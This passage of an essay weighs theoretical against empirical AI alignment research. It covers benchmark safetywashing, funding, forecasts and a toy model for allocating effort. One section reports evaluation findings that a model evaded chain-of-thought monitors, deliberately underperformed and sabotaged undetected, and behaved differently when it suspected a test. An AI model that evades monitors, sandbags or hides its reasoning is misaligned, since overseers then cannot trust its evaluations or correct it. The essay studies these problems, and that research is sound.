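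Existing benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest either. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks merely because they are more capable. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their rankings by capability and by training compute. In the table, 100 per cent would be a perfect match, and a negative figure means that more capable models, or those trained with more compute, tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

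| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in simulated decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
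| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench behave much like additional capability tests. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these tests as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A property can still be important when it correlates highly with capabilities. A model that knows more may really repeat fewer misconceptions, but ordinary scaling then produces the improvement without any safety research. Scaling can also make a safety property worse, as it did with sycophancy, at least in the models available in 2024.

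Engels and colleagues also took the questions for their main Debate experiment from TruthfulQA. More capable judges may have done better there partly because they already knew the answers. If so, their improvement is weak evidence about how judges would do on questions beyond their knowledge, which are the questions debate is meant for.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another AI system read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI described this in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers. But the researchers who did the work, Guan, Wang and colleagues, warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the advantage might not survive new training procedures or even continued scaling.

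In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra did better on alignment evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But Astra was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and says that developers need auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

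A later version of Astra continued the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model was even better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Its results on most alignment evaluations were similar to its predecessor's. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment got worse. He may be too pessimistic, but the scores can't show whether he is, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could score the same as one that always behaves well.

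Reasoning has become harder to read only partly because models have become more capable. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers, who studied the models from GPT-5 to Astra, also pointed to architecture, training methods and the wish to save compute. They had found earlier that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but takes more compute to run. Developers could therefore use compute to make their models easier to oversee, in keeping with Hoogland's rule, but a company that serves millions of requests has a strong reason to avoid the expense.

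Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, fearing that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

### The case for more experiments

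Supporters of empirical work can reply that experiments exposed these problems. Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments for and against working on each safety property, but found that such arguments poorly predicted which properties improve with capability. Gao and colleagues' finding about larger chatbots was counterintuitive. Guan and colleagues had warned in general terms that monitoring might become harder, but OpenAI had to test Astra to learn that monitoring had become harder, and by how much.

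Researchers can also improve their measures. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across language models, because a model also scores better on it by getting more answers right. Another measure, which only compares stated confidence with the actual rate of success, had a 20.1 per cent correlation. Researchers comparing calibration across models can therefore use the second measure to avoid mostly measuring capability. The benchmark that the agents had not seen in Chen and colleagues' study had a similar purpose, since a method that merely suited the visible tests would probably have failed on it.

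Theorists also face the problem of the missing score. To prove that debate is safe in the limit, they need a definition of "safe" that captures what people care about, and they need experiments to show that real debaters satisfy the assumptions of the proof. Their main criticism of empirical work is that the most dangerous failures may not appear in any current model.

Chen and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that their agents can't address a failure that has no benchmark. They suggest training a model to forecast new failures, using what people knew about each generation of AI systems to predict what went wrong in the next, but the model could learn only from failures that someone had noticed.

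## Applying the heterodoxy lesson to alignment

The main reason to support alignment research that doesn't start from current models is that it might find failures nobody has noticed yet. A theorist who works out how any capable, goal-directed system would tend to behave might spot a danger before any system shows it. But such work rarely produces results that can be scored, and most alignment researchers now run experiments on language models. This may resemble the history behind the heterodoxy lesson, when AI researchers crowded into symbolic methods, which gave good early results, and left neural networks to a few holdouts. If alignment researchers are crowding into convenient experiments in the same way, funders should keep the neglected theoretical agendas going. The argument depends on whether theory is neglected and whether today's theorists resemble the neural network researchers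 of 2000.

### Wentworth's selection model

The best-known complaint about crowding comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who works mainly on theory. *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly choose problems that are easy to work on instead of problems that could decide whether humanity survives.

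Wentworth explains how this could happen with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate and soon has some small results, which encourage him and keep him funded. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but it is easier to see that Bob has produced results than to measure how much they matter.

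Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half working on tractable problems and half on hard ones. Each year, funders renew the grants of everyone with results to show, which is 90 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. After four years, 33 people are still working on tractable problems and 3 on hard ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from half to about 9 per cent. It would fall by the same amount however important the hard problems were, because renewal depends only on having results to show.

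The model can therefore explain how a field might come to concentrate on the wrong problems, but it is not evidence that alignment researchers have done so. Wentworth admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but he assumes they are not and refers readers who disagree to other essays.

He describes two further causes. The first is that AI companies choose convenient theories. An imaginary chief executive wants to win the race to advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that, interpreted loosely, might permit racing, so the company adopts a version of that view. The second cause is psychological. A researcher called Carol realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so she would need a method that doesn't rely on accurate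 feedback. She can't see how to begin, so she returns to an easier version of the problem and justifies this afterwards. This psychological claim is hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason for simplifying the problem would do the same.

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says tend to see ways to approach the hard problems. He blames effective altruism student clubs for recruiting people without enough background. He also wants the new recruits to form a mostly separate community, and gives ILIAD, a 2024 conference on theoretical alignment research, as an early example. CIFAR did something like this for neural networks, though Wentworth never mentions the history of that field. One of ILIAD's organisers replied that he was dismissing a lot of solid work. The organiser agreed that mathematical research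 was neglected and might be crucial, but expected any successful theory to succeed by engaging with ordinary empirical work.

### Soares's lost science

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, discusses the history of AI in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He says that early AI researchers tried to develop a theory of how minds work, and most of their successors have given up. The leading developers follow the bitter lesson, and the fastest route to more powerful systems reveals little about how those systems work. Soares thinks that without a science of artificial minds, humanity has little hope of aligning AI that is smarter than people.

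The first obstacle he describes is that developers who understand a system well enough to control its aims also learn how to make it more capable, and he expects the capability gains to come first. The second is that officials can't tell real solutions from fake ones while the science is immature. One company will say that its model rarely uses bad words, another that it has tested for deception and found none, and a third that its AI systems will report each other.

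The third obstacle is that a theory of AI has to work the first time a system could overpower people, and no test fully reproduces that situation. Letting a man play dictator of a town doesn't show what he would do with a real army. Even a well-tested theory can fail under new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in many areas, but it would give the wrong course for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light.

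Soares's reason for wanting theory differs from the heterodoxy lesson. He sees the triumph of neural networks as a setback for science, and many of the people whose ambitions he regrets losing belonged to the symbolic school. He leaves out that Rumelhart and McClelland were also looking for a theory of cognition. His main recommendation is to stop building more capable systems and look for another route to a good future, with "make AI a science again" as a fallback. He doesn't conclude that funders should simply pay for more theory. His first obstacle applies to theory too, since a science of AI would probably make systems more powerful well before it made them safe.

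One reader replied that it was odd to say that AI became less scientific once researchers had working systems to study. The reader's example was the Wright brothers, who concentrated on building better gliders, although people sometimes praise them for solving steering before they added an engine. They discovered that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own data, and solved control quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. This is a good argument for experiments wherever researchers can survive a failure and try again, but it doesn't resolve Soares's third obstacle, which concerns a test that people might not survive.

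### Zhi-Xuan's call for pluralism

In a 2020 talk, Tan Zhi-Xuan, who studies computational cognitive science, said that alignment researchers draw on a narrow set of philosophical views, common in effective altruism and computer science, and that this is risky because human values are complex and varied. Zhi-Xuan wanted the field to learn from other traditions, including non-Western philosophy, and questioned assumptions such as consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and connectionism itself.

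*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) developed part of this criticism. Standard practice, including RLHF, treats people's values as preferences and tries to satisfy them. The paper argues that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on. For example, a pupil might prefer a tutor that hands over the answers, but a good tutor makes the pupil do some of the work. Although the argument is philosophical, developers could test it by training one tutor on pupils' preferences and another on teachers' standards, then comparing how much the pupils learn.

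Of these three critics, Zhi-Xuan relies most directly on past mistakes in AI. In an online discussion of the talk, Zhi-Xuan pointed out that expert systems were fashionable in the 1980s and certain Bayesian methods around 2010, and argued that alignment researchers should therefore hesitate before adopting deep learning because it is popular. Neural networks are now the popular choice, so the heterodoxy lesson drawn from their success becomes a reason for caution about them.

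One objection at the time was that alignment was too small a field to study many kinds of AI. A million researchers should study many kinds, but if there are only five, they should all study the kind most likely to matter. The objection has held up so far, since the most capable systems are still neural networks. But the field has roughly doubled since 2022, so it can now support more variety than it could then.

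The comparison between alignment theorists and the neural network minority is mostly implicit. Wentworth argues from incentives, Soares regrets what the success of neural networks did to AI, and Zhi-Xuan appeals to changing fashions without claiming that theorists are now in the position connectionists once were. Looking at what theorists do helps to judge whether the comparison is a good one.

### Agent foundations

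Agent foundations is the study of how intelligent agents should make decisions. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* lists bounded rationality (reasoning well with limited time) and embedded agency (reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner) among the field's topics.

One of its questions is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. For example, a computer that hasn't calculated a particular digit of π is uncertain about it, even though the digit is fixed. This matters for alignment because an AI system that designs its own successor can't work out in advance everything the successor will conclude.

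Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagined a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price acts as a probability. The prices are good if no trader who uses a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, one share might pay out if the 10th digit of π is a 7, another if the 100th is, another if the 1,000th is, and so on. If these shares kept selling for 20 cents, a trader who sold one of each would pay out only about 10 cents per share on average and could profit without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless the digits follow some pattern that a fast program could find. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set prices this well for all mathematical statements at once.

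The program is far too slow to use, and the proof doesn't show how soon its prices become good. Logical induction therefore answers a precise question but doesn't give developers a method. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the founder of Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, said that the group aims to understand alignment problems through formal definitions, so that other researchers can solve, postpone or avoid them. Its work was not meant to solve most of these problems itself. By this standard, a theorem counts as progress if it changes what engineers do.

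Work on the shutdown problem has moved slightly in this direction. *Corrigibility* set out formal requirements in 2015 and found no goal that met them all. Elliott Thornley later proposed giving an agent no preference about how long it runs, so that it has no reason to resist shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), he and his colleagues tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid and can delay their own shutdown. The agents received less reward if they kept choosing runs of the same length, so they learned to vary the length at random, and they still collected coins effectively. This toy experiment came nine years after the formal requirements, and nobody knows whether the method would work for a system that makes long-term plans.

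### The learning-theoretic agenda

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy wants a theory of intelligent agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. She starts from learning theory, which proves guarantees about programs that don't know in advance what world they are in. It often measures a program's performance by its regret:

regret = reward from the best possible strategy − reward the learner actually gets

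Most proofs that regret will be low assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. But suppose a learner has to choose once between two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 a day forever and the other to nothing. If the good door is equally likely to be on either side, the learner's average regret is 0.5 a day, no matter how capable it is or how long it runs. The mistakes that worry alignment researchers most are irreversible in this way.

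In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy lets the learner occasionally hand a decision to an adviser. The adviser must never walk into a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action, but can otherwise be mediocre. She proved that such a learner can get close to the best possible reward over a long enough period. In the two-door example, the learner would defer to the adviser once and do well from then on.

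The proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states and actions, and the learner must start with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. No such list could include an exact description of the real world, so Kosoy and Alexander Appel have since developed a theory, infra-Bayesianism, that gives guarantees when every hypothesis is only partly right. It would be clear progress to prove a similar guarantee for a learner that is as flexible as a neural network and runs in a reasonable time, or to define a person's goals in a way that lets a learner infer them from that person's behaviour.

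Other mathematicians can check whether Kosoy has proved such a theorem. It is harder to judge whether its assumptions would hold for an AI system that a company is about to train. For example, human advisers do sometimes make irreversible mistakes, and they might make more when advising a system that understands the situation better than they do.

### Singular learning theory

Two networks can give the same answers in training but behave differently afterwards. One might be honest, while the other says whatever its evaluators like to hear. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory could help explain which kind of network will result from training.

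The theory measures how precisely a solution's weights have to be set. Suppose a developer accepts any nearby weights that raise the error by no more than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The number λ is the learning coefficient. A solution with a small λ is simple, in the sense that many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. Watanabe showed that, given *n* training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner favours the solution with the smallest value of approximately

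*nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the solution's average error per example. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has an error of 0.49 and a λ of 50. The learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples and then switches to the complicated one. The lines cross, as they did for general and knowledge-based methods, and the network's behaviour may change abruptly as a result.

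Jesse Hoogland, who proposed the sweet lesson, studied such changes with his colleagues in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They estimated λ repeatedly while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. The changes in λ divided the training into stages, and several of these stages coincided with the model gaining new abilities. For example, the model first learned which words often follow each other, and later to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

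Ordinary tests could also have revealed those abilities, so finding the stages afterwards is only a modest success. It would be much more useful to predict an unwanted behaviour by measuring λ in a large model before any test showed it. Another limitation is that the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, while backpropagation follows the slope of the error and may end up somewhere else.

### Counting theorists and their money

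By one estimate from September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Only 8 belonged to groups devoted to agent foundations, and another 4 to the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research. Together, these 12 made up 2 per cent of the total. The estimate covers organisations that openly work on AI safety, so it leaves out many academics, including some theorists.

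Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts researchers by topic instead, in full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one).

| Topic | What researchers do | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training on their outputs | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out how parts of a network compute its answers | 100–200 |
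| Sparse coding | Break a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts | 50–100 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how abilities form in training, including through singular learning theory | 10–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that methods such as debate are safe in the limit | 5–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Seek a theory of the concepts that different minds share | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Kosoy's programme | 3 |

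The review's estimates for theoretical topics add up to between 14 and 73 people. This total excludes agent foundations, for which the review gives no figure, and counts some people twice because they work on several topics. The first row includes teams that refine products at AI companies, many of whose members wouldn't call themselves safety researchers. Even without that row, far more people study the insides of existing networks than work on all the theoretical topics combined.

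These figures are rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each topic. It also says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so it may miss people who think about a hard problem for years without publishing. Still, theorists are probably between 2 and 10 per cent of the field. By this measure theory is neglected, though that alone doesn't show that it deserves more people.

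Funding for theory has recently been less scarce than researchers. Transformer's news report *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, has since awarded £27 million (about $36 million). In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrates. Its guide for applicants, *Our priority research areas*, runs from the most theoretical questions to the most empirical.

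The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. The announcement doesn't include the share of the money that went to theory. But the number of applications suggests that many researchers outside the existing field would work on alignment if someone paid them.

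OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the other backers. CIFAR, which supported neural networks when they were out of favour, is also a backer. The £27 million is about thirty-five times what CIFAR's neural network programme reportedly received in a year, though the money is split among sixty projects.

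CIFAR also supported its neural network researchers for a decade. The UK government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year. It says other academic grants will follow. A single grant of £50,000 to £1 million can't sustain researchers with a minority view through a decade of poor results, though it can pay for a project.

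### MIRI's change of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had offered theorists that kind of long-term support. Soares works at MIRI, where Garrabrant and his colleagues developed logical induction. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, moved to more engineering-heavy alignment research between 2017 and 2020, and now prioritizes policy and communications.

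In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about changing policy. MIRI said it would continue to support some technical research, but in August Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team. He had been out of work for more than a month and had not yet found a grant. The 2025 count of safety organisations lists ten people for MIRI's former research programme, more than all the remaining agent foundations groups combined.

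In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This is a personal opinion from someone who is hardly neutral, but it shows that MIRI's change of course was not simply an admission that the research had been worthless.

The organisation most committed to agent foundations closed its own team, mainly because it thought time was running out, so this was not a case of hostile reviewers driving out a minority. The episode also shows the danger of relying on one backer. Neural network researchers in Toronto and Lugano had separate sources of money, so no single decision could have ended both groups.

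### How theorists differ from connectionists

Even in their worst years, neural network researchers had working systems, such as cheque readers, and sceptics could compare the systems' error rates with those of rival methods. Nobody has used logical induction or Kosoy's learner for a practical task, and there is no test on which they could beat a rival. Outsiders are therefore much less able to tell a promising theory from one that will never lead anywhere.

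Neural network researchers also benefited from cheaper hardware, but faster chips don't make a definition more accurate. AI systems that prove theorems might help theorists as GPUs helped neural networks, by making a scarce resource abundant. But much of the difficulty in agent foundations is deciding what to prove, and a proof can't show that a definition of "aligned" captures what people want. Empirical researchers, by contrast, benefit directly from cheaper compute because they can run more experiments.

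It is unclear which side of the old dispute the theorists resemble. MIRI was working on agent foundations in 2013, before anyone had a capable language model to experiment on, so theory was one of alignment's first research traditions. Experimenters overtook it when better models arrived. The theorists could therefore be compared with symbolic AI researchers, who also preferred explicit statements to learned weights and lost ground to people with more data and compute. Someone who wanted to cut funding for theory could cite the history of deep learning as easily as someone who wanted to protect it.

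The comparison with connectionism works best when applied to preserving skills. Training deep networks was hard to learn from papers, so it mattered that a few groups kept doing it. Wentworth similarly says he has tried to train people for alignment's hardest problems and found no substitute for years of technical study. If the few specialists in an agenda leave, their successors might need years to catch up. Funding a handful of theorists also costs little, since they need hardly any compute. This is a fair argument for keeping small groups going, but it doesn't depend on neural networks having succeeded.

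### Judging theory without a benchmark

Theorists can reply that their work has its own standards. A proof is right or wrong, and even a negative result can save effort. *Corrigibility* showed that several plausible goals would not make an agent accept shutdown, which gives engineers a reason not to rely on them. Kosoy's theorem specifies what an adviser must be able to do, and anyone can then ask whether real advisers can do it.

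Some theorists now also make predictions about trained networks. Hoogland's group measures λ in real language models, and Arb Research classes the group's work as research on the insides of networks rather than as theory. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, two Stanford physicists of the kind Wentworth wants to recruit, have a training method that is one of the UK AI Security Institute's sixty projects. Current methods may settle on any of many solutions, and nobody can predict which. Training with the new method follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to steer it towards safer solutions. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test this at a meaningful scale, and their experiments could show that they are wrong.

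A funder could therefore ask each theoretical agenda to say in advance what would count as failure. Singular learning theory would fail if researchers never learned anything from λ that they couldn't learn from easier measurements. But the deadlines would have to be generous, because a theorist who needs a checkable result every two years will look for questions that can produce one, and Wentworth's selection effect will start again inside the theory programme.

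### Minorities that run experiments

A protected minority can be made up of experimenters, as the neural network researchers mostly were. Their closest counterpart in alignment may therefore be an unpopular experimental programme. Wentworth himself says that people other than theorists can make progress on the hard problems.

Arb Research's data include several small programmes of this kind. Steven Byrnes studies how circuits in the human brain produce social and moral instincts, in case developers of brain-like AI could build in something similar. Arb Research estimates that between one and five people do this work. About fifteen people at AE Studio, a software company, look for promising empirical ideas that others have overlooked and build prototypes of them. They also offer to work with theorists who need engineers, which could give a neglected theory its first test.

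A funder who supported only theory would miss these experimental minorities, and might also pay for theory that already has plenty of support. Experimental minorities can produce results that surprise people who thought their approach was hopeless, which agent foundations usually can't do. Neural network researchers eventually won over their critics this way.

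## Dividing alignment effort when time may be short

Neural network researchers had decades to win over their critics. AlexNet came 26 years after the *Nature* paper on backpropagation, and the delay didn't make it less valuable. But an alignment theory could come too late. If a company builds an AI system that people can't control, discovering ten years later how to have made it safe doesn't help. Nobody knows the deadline, meaning the last date on which a solution could still help. Both lessons depend on it, because a method that takes twenty years to overtake its rivals, or a minority that takes twenty years to be proved right, is a good investment only if the field has twenty years.

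### How much time forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), their colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance that an automated coder will arrive by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive by January 2035.

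Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, expected it in 2047. The survey counted an AI as AGI only if it outperformed 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

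The gap widened on 10 November, when the AI Futures Project published another update, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. All its forecasters now thought that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. They gave AI that can do all white-collar work a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. That milestone is about as demanding as the survey's definition of AGI, so different definitions can't explain a gap of twenty years.

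The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, after 11 weeks of investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Ramez Naam objects, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the fast forecasts extrapolate from tidy benchmark tasks. In data OpenAI has published on its everyday research work, the length of task that its models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Naam has little evidence from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures.

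The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would postpone the dates. A funder can't settle these disputes, so it has to plan for several deadlines. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for a later date.

### A theory that needs twenty years

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the deadline is 5 years away, a 30 per cent chance that it is 15 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 30. A theory that needs 20 years of work would be finished in time only in the last case, so it has a 20 per cent chance of meeting the deadline. If AI did enough of the research to halve the time to 10 years, the theory would also be finished in time for a 15-year deadline, and the chance would rise to 50 per cent. The theory may still be wrong. If it has a 10 per cent chance of working,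 the chance that it is finished in time and works is 2 per cent at the slower speed and 5 per cent at the faster one.

Experiments produce something every year, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that if a share *s* of the field runs experiments for *t* years, the chance that their results are good enough is

0.6 × (1 − e^(−*st*/10))

The 0.6 is a ceiling because 40 per cent of the time no amount of experimenting would solve the problem. Suppose, finally, that the theory needs a tenth of the field and that extra people wouldn't speed it up.

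| Deadline | Probability | Success if everyone runs experiments | Success of experiments if a tenth of the field does theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| 15 years | 30% | 46.6% | 44.4% |
| 30 years | 20% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| Average | | 37.2% | 35.4% |

Moving a tenth of the field to theory lowers the chance that experiments succeed by 1.8 percentage points. A theory that takes 20 years arrives in time in 20 per cent of cases. Experiments fail in 44 per cent of those cases, and the theory works in 10 per cent of those failures, which adds 0.9 points. The mixed field then succeeds 36.3 per cent of the time, less often than a field that runs only experiments. A theory that takes 10 years adds 2.5 points, which raises the mixed field to 37.9 per cent, slightly above experiments alone. A field that did only theory would succeed 2 per cent of the time if the theory took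 20 years and 5 per cent if it took 10.

The next table shows how likely the theory must be to work before it deserves its share of the field.

| Change to the example | 20-year theory | 10-year theory |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 7% |
| Experiments have a ceiling of 10% instead of 60% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| The deadline is 5 years with 90% probability, 15 with 7% and 30 with 3% | never worth it | 36% |
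| The theory needs half the field instead of a tenth | never worth it | 38% |

The ceiling on what experiments can achieve makes the biggest difference. Wentworth and Soares think the usual experiments have little chance of solving the problem, and on that assumption even a theory with a 2 per cent chance deserves support. Someone who expects experiments to work more often than not should demand much better odds from a theory. Much of the argument over funding theory is therefore about how far experiments can go, which forecasts of AI progress won't settle.

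A funder who believes the November forecasts (the third row) should support almost no slow theory, however good it is. The last row shows that the case for funding theory depends on theory being cheap.

The example undervalues theory by ignoring partial results, such as the flawed goals that *Corrigibility* ruled out. But it also overvalues theory, because it assumes that developers can use the theory on the day it is finished and that they will notice when experiments have failed and they need it.

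Effort spent on delaying the deadline could do more than either kind of research. If ten percentage points of probability moved from the 5-year deadline to the 15-year one, experiments alone would succeed 39.5 per cent of the time, a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 0.8 from adding the faster theory. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, whose turn to mathematics Aschenbrenner had criticised, now wants AI companies to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. But research and campaigning need different people, so a mathematician who gives up theory won't necessarily be useful as a lobbyist.

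### Buying theory with compute

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were becoming more capable, which does not by itself show that halving the time for a theory is realistic. AI improves the prospects of theory only if it speeds up theory more than everything else. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the deadlines of 5, 15 and 30 years become 2.5, 7.5 and 15 years, and a theory that now takes 10 years is again ready in time in only 20 per cent of cases. Faster development also affects experimenters. As Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it helps to build the next.

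It might do so for the parts of theory that consist of proving things. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, estimates that AI systems can handle software tasks about 20 times longer when the results are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's usual set of tasks. The author had expected about four times. A mathematical proof is also inexpensive to check if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how this differs from having one AI check another's work. The kernel applies fixed rules literally, whereas a language model works statistically. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in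 the others.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians are left to find those errors, and a release of this size could easily include more unchecked manuscripts than they have time to read.

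A much more famous result followed six weeks later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

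Experts hadn't expected this so soon. In a survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. One such surprise is a reason to doubt slow forecasts for mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about research whose answers are harder to check.

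A theorist with a precise conjecture can now use compute to try to prove it. Theorem-proving has become a general method that improves with compute, so the scaling lesson no longer favours experiments over theory so clearly. But someone still has to decide what to prove and whether the result matters.

### Posing the question and judging the answer

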